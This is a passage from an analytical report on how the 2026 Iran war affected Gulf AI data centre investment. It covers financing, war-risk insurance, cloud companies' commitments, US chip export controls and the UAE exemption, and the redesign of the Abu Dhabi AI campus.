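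Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, told CNBC that investment decisions were taking longer because of the threats to the region. Lawyers who work on such deals are well placed to notice delays, but his remark does not show how many deals had slowed or by how much.

The investment firm KKR was more optimistic. Its executive Tara Davies called AI infrastructure "a game that lasts decades". KKR had good reasons to sound confident, since it both invests and raises money in the Gulf. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that it signed a $5 billion data centre agreement with the Emirati telecoms group e& in January 2025 and bought a stake in Gulf Data Hub, one of the region's largest independent operators. Semafor reported that Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund is backing a $10 billion AI infrastructure company alongside KKR, Nvidia and the American power company Vistra. Davies's remark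 is compatible with KKR either investing heavily in the Gulf during the war or waiting several years.

G42 and Humain told CNBC that they remained committed, as state-backed companies in their position would be expected to say. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, who had no project to defend, said the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf".

Tom's Hardware reported that developers were already looking at sites further east, but the evidence it gave was a forecast. Mayank Maheshwari, an equity analyst at Morgan Stanley, said hyperscalers "could divert" projects from the Middle East to South-East Asia, Japan and Australia. Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank said the war could yet squeeze investment.

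Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks disagreed, saying he saw no slowdown and that "the volumes of work are only up". But Control Risks advises companies on security, so a war creates more work for it even if nobody starts a new data centre. Whyte accepted that some foreign investors might hesitate but did not expect the effect to last.

Computer Weekly's *How geopolitical instability could reshape Gulf datacentre investments and sovereign AI strategies* relied on one named expert, Mehdi Paryavi, who heads the International Data Center Authority, an industry body. He expected investors to demand "a new premium" for the region and recommended spreading computing across more sites, which would also bring his industry more business. The article also reported that unnamed observers expected investors to recalculate their risks before considering withdrawal.

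Paul Bloch, co-founder of the data storage company DDN, told Semafor that a large data centre project that cost $100 million five months earlier, in December 2025, now probably cost $200–250 million. Although the fighting began during those months, the increase had little to do with the war, and Bloch blamed worldwide competition for resources. He knew the Gulf market because DDN sells equipment to G42, but his estimate does not show that building there had become more expensive than building elsewhere.

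On 11 June 2026, the German public radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk published *KI als neues Öl* ("AI as the new oil"), an on-site report from the UAE about the country's attempt to become an AI superpower.

Most of the May coverage was therefore forecasts and declarations of confidence. The main reports of changed behaviour were Pure DC's pause and the slower deals at BCLP. Iran had not stopped the Abu Dhabi campus, but it had made at least some private investors hesitate. This qualifies Soliman's claim on 22 May that Iran had attacked the data centres to create hesitation about the UAE's plans and had failed.

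### Loans, returns and service guarantees

A developer usually borrows much of the cost of a data centre and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. The lender wants the rent, after running costs, to exceed the loan payments by a safe margin. Suppose a site costs $1 billion, the developer borrows $700 million, and the loan payments are $80 million a year. If the lender requires 1.3 times the payments, the site must earn $104 million a year after running costs.

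If the lender becomes nervous and requires income of 1.5 times the loan payments, the same income supports payments of only about $69 million, and the loan shrinks to roughly $607 million. The developer then has to find another $93 million of its own, even though the building, tenant and interest rate are unchanged. A state-owned company can ask its government for the money. Tom's Hardware expected smaller projects that depend on outside debt, cautious institutions or multinational customers with other options to struggle most.

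Lenders and shareholders may also want a higher return. Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, said in late March that the region faced a "risk premium" because data centres might be "blown up", according to Ma, a New York University professor who writes about sovereign wealth funds. The Trump administration had itself promoted the Gulf projects. If the people financing a $1 billion site wanted two percentage points more, the site would have to earn an extra $20 million a year, slightly more than the roughly $19 million it might save on electricity by being in the Gulf rather than America.

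The war could also make borrowing more expensive for data centres everywhere. David Miller of Catalyst Funds told Liu and Eadicicco, in *Trump helped build the Middle East’s AI ambitions*, that war-driven inflation could keep American interest rates high. This would slow the industry without making the Gulf less competitive, because loans for data centres in Texas would cost more too.

Cloud companies that rent data centres typically guarantee their own customers that a service will be available for a stated share of each month. A guarantee of 99.99% allows about four minutes of downtime in 30 days. A company that misses the target usually credits the customer's bill, but the credit may be worth far less than the business the customer lost. These guarantees also commonly exclude events outside the company's control, including war.

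A bank in Dubai therefore cannot rely on the guarantee to pay for an Iranian attack. It can protect itself only by keeping a working copy elsewhere or choosing a different region from the start. In September AWS announced that some customers' data was permanently lost, although Tom's Hardware had argued in May that the damaged data centres had largely survived "once restored".

### War-risk insurance

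Ordinary commercial property insurance pays for damage from fires, storms and accidents but normally excludes war damage, including fires started by missiles. Owners who want protection have to buy separate political violence insurance, which can cover terrorism, sabotage, civil unrest and, in its broadest form, war. They usually need additional cover for rent lost while the site is closed.

The exact wording of a policy matters in the Gulf because it may cover terrorism but not an attack by a state. If an unidentified attacker's drone hit a data centre, the owner and the insurer could spend years arguing over whether the damage was covered. For example, nobody has independently confirmed who launched the drone that damaged the Barakah nuclear plant in May.

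Specialist insurers sell war cover for property on land, so AI-Radar's description of war damage as uninsurable is too strong as a general statement. It may still be true of a particular site if no insurer will offer enough cover at a price the owner can pay. The Next Web lists higher insurance rates among the costs of building in the Gulf, and MEA Tech Watch's *Gulf AI ambitions enter a new geopolitical reality* says insurers were reconsidering the Abu Dhabi campus and the Saudi government's Hexagon data centre. Neither article gives a premium, and insurers seldom publish what they charge for individual sites.

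At an illustrative rate of 1% a year, the premium on a $1 billion site would be $10 million. A rate of about 1.9% would cancel the whole $19 million saving on electricity.

The attacks of early March allow a rough estimate of what an insurer might need to charge. Ma counts three data centres affected by the strikes, or 1.3% of the Gulf's 233. If each damaged site lost half its value and insurers expected one such round of attacks a year, the average annual loss would be about $6.4 million for each $1 billion insured, or 0.64%. The premium would have to be higher than that to cover the insurer's expenses and profit, and higher still because the attacks resumed later in the year.

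But the risk was spread very unevenly. All three damaged sites belonged to AWS, which needs at least three data centres to run a region and had two regions in the area. If it had six data centres there, half of them were damaged within two days. On the same assumptions, the average loss would be $250 million for each $1 billion insured, and no sensible owner would pay a premium high enough to cover that. An insurer would therefore consider who the tenant was as well as how strong the building was. It might offer affordable cover to a Gulf bank's private data centre but refuse to insure a building next door leased to Amazon.

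The projects' size also makes them hard to insure. Insurers limit how much they can lose in one place so that a single attack cannot bankrupt them. At the midpoint of Soliman's estimate, one gigawatt of AI computing costs $40 billion, comparable to all the insured damage from a major hurricane. Private insurers are unlikely to cover the full value of Stargate UAE against war, let alone the 5 GW campus. The owners of the buildings and chips would then carry most of the risk themselves unless a government guaranteed to compensate them.

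The table shows how these costs could add up on a site worth $1 billion. The insurance premium and the higher return are assumptions. Fattah and colleagues reported the cost of protection, which comes from Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels.

| Change | Assumption | Effect on a $1 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| War-risk insurance | Premium of 1% a year | Costs $10 million a year |
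| Higher return for lenders and investors | 2 percentage points | Costs $20 million a year |
| Walls and server protection | 5–7% of the price, spread over five years | Costs $10–14 million a year |
| Late opening | One month, with the chips already bought | Costs about $17 million once |
| Cheaper electricity | 5.5 cents per kWh instead of 12 | Saves about $19 million a year |

On these assumptions, the first three items would cost $40–44 million a year, more than twice the saving on electricity. A Gulf government could make up the difference with free land, cheap loans or a guarantee against war damage. The project would then look as attractive to the American tenant as before, but the state would be paying for the risk.

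### The cloud companies' public commitments

Amazon had the most to lose in the Gulf of any American company and also spoke most warmly about it. In March Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told CNN that his long-term optimism about the region was as strong as ever, Liu and Eadicicco reported. When CNBC asked in May, Amazon pointed to Garman's remarks about the company's excitement about the region. Neither statement included a sum or a date. Amazon had reason to reassure Gulf governments, which are large customers and partners in new projects.

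Google and Microsoft declined to comment to CNBC, and Cisco and Oracle, partners in Stargate UAE, did not respond. In early September, Microsoft again declined to comment, and OpenAI told Fattah and colleagues that it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

The companies' silence is weak evidence that they were preparing to leave. Announcing a retreat would offend governments that invest in the AI industry, and announcing new buildings might draw Iran's attention to them. The companies also had little to lose by saying nothing. When an American hyperscaler leases a data centre from a Gulf company, the Gulf company has most of the money at stake until the hyperscaler installs its chips. The hyperscaler can wait until the building is ready before deciding how many chips to send.

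The only new commitments were in Saudi Arabia. Amazon said it would offer up to 50 MW in a new AI zone by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its first Saudi cloud region would open in November 2026. Fifty megawatts is 1% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus, so Amazon was staying in the market with a small investment.

Spreading work across regions can be profitable for a cloud company. Amazon's shares rose after the March strikes, partly because analysts thought customers would pay for more copies of their data, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). A customer that once rented storage only in Bahrain might now also rent it in Frankfurt. The Gulf would keep part of that customer's business, and Amazon would earn more from the customer.

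IDC's *Digital Fortresses in the Desert* (July 2026) found that the war had forced companies in the region to rethink their cloud arrangements, but said they were adding resilience without slowing their cloud and AI plans. Computer Weekly's *AI infrastructure investment in the Middle East enters a new geopolitical reality* noted that data rules limited how much banks in particular could change these arrangements.

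Winston Ma's emphasis shifted from the resilience of the Gulf's AI infrastructure to whether hyperscalers would commit to it long term, which remained uncertain. In April he wrote that the infrastructure had passed its first major test and was "proving remarkably fireproof". His main evidence was that only three of 233 data centres had been damaged and that state investors had kept their commitments. That count understates the damage, because the loss of those three was enough to disable most of an AWS region. By September he was telling Fattah and colleagues that hyperscalers would probably spread their risk around the world. He said the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from those companies.

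### India, South-East Asia and Europe

Companies moved a good deal of existing cloud work out of the Gulf because AWS told them to. There is much less evidence that they moved planned data centres.

India was the first alternative to attract attention. Capacity's *The Gulf gamble* (2026), published nine days after the first strike, argued that India was the closest practical destination for companies leaving the damaged AWS regions. Cables already linked the Gulf to Mumbai, and India had 1.4 GW of data centre capacity in mid-2025, which forecasters expected to double within two years. A draft national policy offered conditional tax exemptions for up to 20 years.

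Most of this growth began before the war. Investors had committed more than $14.6 billion to Indian data centres since 2020, and OpenAI had announced plans for a 1 GW site in India. Capacity did not name any company that had moved a Gulf project to India. It also described serious obstacles. India's grid is too unreliable for some large sites, which then need a lot of diesel generation, and Mumbai, Chennai and Bengaluru are short of water. The draft policy might also change or stall.

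India still competes with the Gulf for data centre customers, even if no project relocates there. The Abu Dhabi campus was meant to serve Indian users from about 2,000 km away. A data centre in Mumbai would serve them faster and would not depend on cables near Iran. Each gigawatt that hyperscalers build in India, for whatever reason, leaves fewer customers for the Gulf to win.

In South-East Asia, Malaysia had already attracted Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company ByteDance with cheaper land and power than neighbouring Singapore. Singapore has excellent connections but is a poor substitute for a multi-gigawatt site in the desert. It stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because it was short of land and electricity.

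The best evidence of money moving to Asia comes from Gulf investors. The Qatari telecoms company Ooredoo committed $800 million to Zankore, an Indonesian AI computing company, according to Semafor's *Gulf investors turn to Asia for AI opportunities* (2026). Zankore plans to open 200 MW of capacity in 2027, about twice what Qatar had installed or under construction at the end of 2024. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala was also considering leading a $6.3 billion investment in a 500 MW site in Akita, Japan. Semafor linked this interest to conflict in the Middle East and Europe, which made Asian markets look more stable. But Ooredoo had been in Indonesia for nearly two decades and might have invested there without the conflict.

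Europe seemed likely to gain business from storing backup copies of data. In March an unnamed private equity manager told *Semafor* that interest in European data centres was even stronger than expected. *Capacity* suggested Poland as a location, because European Union law applies there and network delays are acceptable for some Middle Eastern customers. These advantages suit banks and governments that need backups. They matter less to an AI company looking for several gigawatts of power, because electricity in parts of Europe costs more than twice as much as in the Gulf.

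Some demand may even have been moving towards the Gulf. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from September, reports that Silicon Valley companies were considering moving some of their computing abroad and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were competing for it. The war had not removed the obstacles developers faced in the United States. But the companies were only exploring a move, so this evidence is no firmer than Morgan Stanley's forecast of a shift to Asia.

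### Delays and cancellations

In March, analysts tied their predictions to the length of the war. Paul Meeks of Freedom Capital Markets told Liu and Eadicicco that if the war lasted a couple of months, "you have to reassess just about everything". Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities expected technology companies to delay some plans and cut back others. *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, predicted that American-led investment would remain resilient over the long term.

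The war lasted much longer than two months, and sources reported far more delays than cancellations. The Next Web, Tom's Hardware and Computer Weekly do not name a company that cancelled a Gulf data centre because of the war, and neither do Fattah and colleagues in their broader account from September. Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion partnership with Qatar a week after the first strikes, Ma reported. EnterpriseAM wrote in May that investors, hyperscalers and AI companies were still backing more than $80 billion of data centres in the region.

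Waiting can bring a larger average gain than building now, so an investor might pause a project without abandoning it. Suppose a developer can build a data centre for $1 billion. The site will be worth $1.2 billion if the war ends and $700 million if the attacks continue, and the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the war ends. Building now brings an average gain of 0.7 × $200 million − 0.3 × $300 million, or $50 million. If the developer waits and builds only if the war ends, the average gain is 0.7 × $200 million, or $140 million, less the cost of starting late.

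Waiting can therefore be better even for someone who expects the project to succeed. It becomes expensive if a tenant will not wait or the developer has already bought chips that are losing value. This may explain why projects already under construction continued while Pure DC held back new investment. State-backed companies also had reasons to keep building that the calculation leaves out, such as showing that Iran could not stop them.

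By September international investors had split. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data centre operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred. Some foreign investors were "going ahead almost as intensely as before", he said, while others preferred to wait. One large private equity group was looking for Gulf data centres to buy and later sell at a higher price. Such purchases would transfer existing data centres from cautious owners to bolder ones without adding capacity.

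Humain's attempt to raise an initial $2.5 billion from domestic and foreign investors should give a better idea of private demand. If foreign institutions provide much of the money on ordinary commercial terms, that will show they accept the risk. The deal will be little evidence of what private investors think if the money comes mainly from Saudi state funds, or only with a government guarantee.

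Late projects are harder to interpret. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) noted that data centres were already taking longer to build, so the war does not explain every missed date. Owners may also redesign a project, and The Straits Times reported that Abu Dhabi was doing so with its campus by September. A redesigned site could open later, cost more or be smaller without anyone announcing a cancellation.

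A pause can also quietly become permanent. Wojtaszek was waiting for the situation to stabilise, but Fattah and colleagues reported that the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again by early September. A developer that keeps its money out of the Gulf for long enough will find other uses for it, and its prospective tenants may sign leases elsewhere.

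## American chips and the alliance with Washington

Even with a tenant, a loan and a power connection, a Gulf data centre cannot run advanced AI without the right chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. The war brought the UAE closer to Washington on chip exports. On 10 July 2026, three days after American strikes on Iran resumed, the United States began letting certain buyers in the UAE import AI chips without a licence.

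### How the United States controls the chips

American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The US government claims authority over the chips even when they are shipped straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi, because the factories use American technology.

An exporter selling chips to a controlled destination applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The exporter gives the recipient, the end user, the number of chips and their purpose. BIS consults other departments before it grants or refuses the licence, and it often attaches conditions such as security measures at the site or regular reports. Each licence covers a fixed quantity for a named buyer, so a campus that grows in stages may need several.

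The main purpose of US export controls on AI chips is to keep computing power from China. Washington has been tightening them since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In late 2023 it extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including all six Gulf states, because Chinese companies might obtain chips there. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for the whole world. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, the day Trump arrived in Riyadh, that it would not enforce that rule, but the Gulf states still needed licences under the 2023 requirement.

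### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia promised

The Abu Dhabi campus is based on an agreement between the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion, the transfer of chips to buyers Washington has not approved. The two governments also agreed to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks on who uses the computing, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. These checks matter because customers can rent the chips remotely without taking possession of them.

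The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. MGX and its partners have since bought Aligned Data Centers, whose nominal capacity of 5 GW matches that of the planned UAE campus. But buying an existing company does not in itself add capacity in the United States.

Responsible Statecraft reports that Washington also required G42 and Humain to phase out equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and give up investments in Chinese technology platforms before it would approve chip exports. Humain was founded only in May 2025, so its commitment was mostly about future purchases. The conditions applied only to these two companies, and Chinese technology companies still operate in the Gulf. Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and Alibaba has data centres in Dubai.

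Saudi Arabia signed its own Strategic AI Partnership with the United States in November 2025. That month the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and Humain, on condition that they met what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements.

### How many chips

American law keeps the details of individual licences confidential, so the public figures come from official announcements, companies and the press. These figures also mix chips of very different power. A GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is many times as powerful as an A100, which dates from 2020.

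| Recipient | Number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Delivered by November 2025, according to Microsoft |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Licensed in September 2025 |
| All buyers in the UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Preliminary deal reported by Reuters in May 2025 |
| G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Approved in November 2025 |
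| Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Approved in November 2025 |
| Humain | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips | Planned supply, according to CSIS |

The first approvals were small compared with Humain's plans. If a rack of 72 Blackwell processors draws 130 kW, the 35,000 approved chips would need about 63 MW before cooling, or twice that if the Commerce Department was counting modules that each hold two processors. Either amount would be enough for Humain's first sites but far too little for its target of 1.9 GW by 2030. The 600,000 chips that CSIS mentions would draw about 1.1 GW. If each approved chip is a single processor, Humain had permission for about 6% of that number.

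### The July 2026 exemption for the UAE

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how easily companies can export to them. In July it moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the group's only member outside the international export control regimes, and neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel is in the group, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

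The change did not open the whole country to AI chips. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), names the buyers who no longer need a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned companies do not qualify.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

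The final recipient and every end user have to be on the list. A private bank in Dubai that wanted its own AI servers would still need a licence. Stargate UAE is in a much better position, because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all approved. The list sets no limit on the number of chips.

BIS also made it easier to send the UAE military equipment and satellites, but on different terms. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, press coverage wrongly described all these goods as licence-free. Most still require a licence, though the UAE now has access to more exceptions, each with its own conditions.

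BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but one licence can cover tens of thousands of chips. The main benefit for an approved company is that it can order chips without wondering whether BIS will agree in time. However, BIS made the change without asking for public comment and could reverse it in the same way.

If G42 and Core42 do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, their approval expires and they have to apply again. (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 10 April, but the rule itself gives 6 April.) BIS's explanation of the rule includes no test for what would make them American. Days after the change, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث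 بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A small sale seems unlikely to be enough, since Microsoft and Silver Lake had already invested in G42. Moving G42's headquarters or handing control to Americans would be a far larger concession for Abu Dhabi.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it was unclear what Washington had gained from the change. BIS justified it mainly by citing the UAE's trade with and investment in the United States, its own export controls and its help in the war, all of which Washington already had. The demand that G42 and Core42 become American was new. The change also gives American companies a chance to sell more, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

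MGX attracted the sharpest criticism. It still needs licences, but BIS said it intended to review applications involving the fund favourably. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the decision, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. The connection gives Congress a reason to scrutinise any future favours, though it does not prove that the investment influenced BIS. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the two Emirati firms the easing exempts, defended it as good for AI security in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

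The BIS rule gives the UAE licence-free access to American chips. Alhurra attributes this access to the UAE's membership of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on technology supply chains, but joining Pax Silica would not give another Gulf state the same access. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman still need licences.

### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing from somebody else's data centre, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this too. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies using remote access to get round the limits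 on physical shipments.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere, including the Gulf. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To calculate a chip's score, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s reach the threshold, and the servers that hold them draw about 1 MW.

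Chinese customers would exceed the limit if they rented 0.1% of Stargate UAE, or an even smaller share with newer chips. The licence requirement would then cover all new advanced chips for the data centre, including those for other customers. Operators cannot avoid this by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds together sites that share work over a network.

The July exemption does not cover the new rule, which controls how buyers use the chips. BIS stated in July that its approvals did not override such controls. G42, Microsoft and the other approved companies therefore also have to check for Chinese customers. An operator that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing for recommendation systems, which choose what a shopping or social media app shows its users, is exempt.

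The rule probably has little immediate effect on the Abu Dhabi campus, because the two governments had already reserved its computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. It could matter more over time, because if Western demand fell short, a Gulf operator could no longer fill empty capacity with large Chinese customers unless Washington agreed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says BIS could also punish a country that tolerated evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

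The same rule may help the Gulf against some of its rivals. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports, so Microsoft can still expand in Malaysia. Expansion is harder for local companies. Zankore, the Indonesian firm backed by Qatar's Ooredoo, will probably need licences for its chips.

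### Whether the alliance made the Gulf a target

Writing for CSIS, Joseph Farsakh argues that close ties to Washington increased the danger to the Gulf states. The UAE had aligned itself most closely, signing the 2020 Abraham Accords, which established relations with Israel, and working closely with Israeli intelligence. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance, and in his account Iran attacked them less fiercely. He says advisers in Gulf royal courts were asking whether alignment had made their countries safer or "paint[ed] a target" on them.

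The UAE and Bahrain are the only Gulf states that signed the Abraham Accords, and the only ones where Iran is known to have hit data centres. This is consistent with his argument, but they were also the only Gulf states with an AWS region. Microsoft runs a cloud region in the UAE too, yet the reported strikes hit only sites that Amazon owned or used. Iran may therefore have been targeting Amazon rather than countries that signed the Accords.

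Iran also attacked the energy industries of Gulf states that had kept their distance from Israel. Its missiles did lasting damage to Qatar's gas plants, and it hit power and desalination plants in Kuwait. Both countries host American forces, which gave Iran a reason to attack them whatever their policy on Israel or AI.

In Responsible Statecraft, Muhammad Saad blames American policy more directly. He argues that the conditions on chip exports were a "loyalty test", and that Washington then made the data centres targets by using commercial AI infrastructure in its military operations. No public evidence shows that the sites Iran hit were used for military work. The chip agreements of May 2025 cannot explain Amazon's presence in the Gulf, because the company opened its Bahrain cloud region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022.

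His argument is stronger for G42. The IRGC put G42 on its target list after the company had sided with American suppliers, and an Emirati firm using Huawei equipment might have interested Iran less. The argument also holds even if the buildings had no military use. If Iran wanted to put economic pressure on the United States, American ownership was reason enough to attack, and a Chinese company's data centre nearby would have been a much less useful target.

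### What the Gulf governments did next

Farsakh expected the Gulf states to seek more autonomy, with Qatar and Kuwait as the model, but did not predict a rupture. He warned that Gulf governments could slow their investment or send it elsewhere if they came to doubt the partnership, but thought they were unlikely to redirect their technology investment. His forecast on technology is close to that of Alexander, who wrote in the Baker Institute paper that no sharp break with Washington was likely.

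The UAE said early on that there was "no change" to its investment priorities, and the governor of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund said the fund measured its returns in decades, according to MEPEI, a Middle East research institute. Such statements were easy to make, and governments that still needed chips and air defences had every reason to make them. Gulf funds' investments are better evidence of continuity, since nearly half of the money they invested in 2026 went to the United States.

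The UAE's conduct since then fits Farsakh's forecast poorly. It accepted an arrangement that calls for its leading AI company to become American. BIS also publicly credited it with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, which suggests the UAE is not stepping back. Washington was seeking closer ties too, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio toured the Gulf in July. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) described AI as a new reason for the United States to value the region, beyond oil and military bases.

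The Gulf states show some signs of independence from Washington outside technology. Qatar and Oman tried to mediate between Washington and Tehran in July. Alhurra reports that the UAE has bought and used Cheongung, a South Korean air defence system that is much cheaper than its American counterparts. Buying from another American ally makes the UAE less dependent on American factories without putting its chip approvals at risk.

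There is little evidence of a new turn towards China. June Park of Singapore Management University told Alhurra that the war had created openings for Beijing in the region. Her examples were the Korean missiles and the use of Chinese drones by groups allied with Iran. Neither involves a Gulf government buying from China. Alhurra also reports that Mubadala, which helps to finance G42, has more than $200 billion invested in China. That figure is probably wrong, because it would be over half of the roughly $330 billion the fund managed at the end of 2024. Mubadala was also investing in China long before the war.

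Gulf companies can use Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and the limits on chip exports do not stop an Emirati company from running one on Nvidia hardware. Abu Dhabi's AI university adapted its reasoning model, K2 Think, from an Alibaba model.

In the war year, Gulf companies also gained a practical reason to keep such models. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, Alhurra reports. Anthropic had fixed the security problem behind the order by 1 July. During those weeks, a customer in Abu Dhabi who relied on those models would have lost access to them even with a data centre full of approved American chips, but could have kept running any model it had already downloaded.

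## The redesign of the Abu Dhabi AI campus

The July exemption set no limit on the chips G42 could import for the UAE-US AI Campus. On 11 September 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5 GW project because of the war. It was no longer certain that the campus would be in one place.

### What Reuters reported

The plan that the US Department of Commerce published in May 2025 put all the data centres on one campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was changing this plan. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering building some underground. Two of the sources said data centres for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The country's main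 mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east.

Moving military data to separate sites would also give the commercial data centres a stronger legal claim to be civilian objects.

The sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who knew about the discussions. They said the review began soon after Iran's first attacks on the Gulf states. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

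G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. This is compatible with what the sources said, since two of them expected the first phase to continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and only the rest to move elsewhere.

The redesign mainly concerns the 4 GW of the campus outside Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first phase. Those 4 GW had no construction dates even before the war. Stargate UAE is the part least likely to move, and the $30 billion is its price alone, so the headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, goes too far. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page on which the research group Epoch AI tracks the project, describes a satellite image from November 2025 with two partly built data centres and no clear sign of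 any others. Officials could still change most of the campus without demolishing anything.

### Disagreement about the location

Reuters puts the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. But *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's industry directory, lists it under Masdar City, a planned district beside Abu Dhabi's main airport and roughly 20 km from the base. Accounts of Iran's threat video also differ. TechSpot says the video showed a seemingly empty spot near the coast, while Stan says its map put the site next to the air base. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives only the general area and says the exact location is not public.

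Reuters' account is the most convincing because it comes from people who know the project. Even the size of the campus is in doubt. The National (2025) puts it at 19.2 square kilometres, about a quarter less than the official figure.

The base exposes the campus to stray weapons and debris, but its air defences may also cover the data centres.

### How the protective measures work

Iran has attacked data centres with weapons that carry very different amounts of explosive. The Shahed drones that hit the UAE sites in March carry roughly 50 kg. A cruise missile, which Iranian state media said Iran used in Bahrain in July, can carry several hundred kilograms, so a building that survives a drone strike may not survive a missile.

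Dispersal limits how much one attack can destroy. If the UAE spread 4 GW over 16 sites, losing one would remove about 6% of that capacity. But dispersal does not protect the individual sites. Each would still be worth $7.5 billion at Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, while a drone costs only tens of thousands of dollars. AWS had also spread out its UAE data centres, and drones still hit two of them. Sites in Ras Al Khaimah would be much closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so their defenders would have less warning.

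Burying servers protects them much better. A small drone explodes at the surface, and a few metres of earth and reinforced concrete can absorb the blast. Tens of metres of rock would stop almost any conventional weapon Iran has. When the United States attacked Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025, it used bombs weighing 13.6 tonnes, and Iran has nothing comparable.

AI computers take up little space. At 130 kW a rack, 1 GW of them would fill about 7,700 racks. If each rack needs 5 square metres, including the aisles, they would fit on about 4 hectares of floor, compared with 2,600 hectares for the campus. Burying the computers is therefore more practical than it sounds, but it is too late for the first two buildings, which were already under construction above ground before the war.

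One option for those buildings is blast-resistant concrete, which can stop fragments and falling debris and can keep a wall standing when a drone explodes nearby, as one did at the Amazon site in Bahrain on 2 March. Keeping explosions at a distance also helps a great deal. At twice the distance, it takes eight times as much explosive to produce the same peak pressure, though the pressure from the larger explosion lasts longer. A large missile that hits the roof directly would probably still break through. Concrete also cannot keep out the water used to fight fires, which added to the damage at Amazon's sites.

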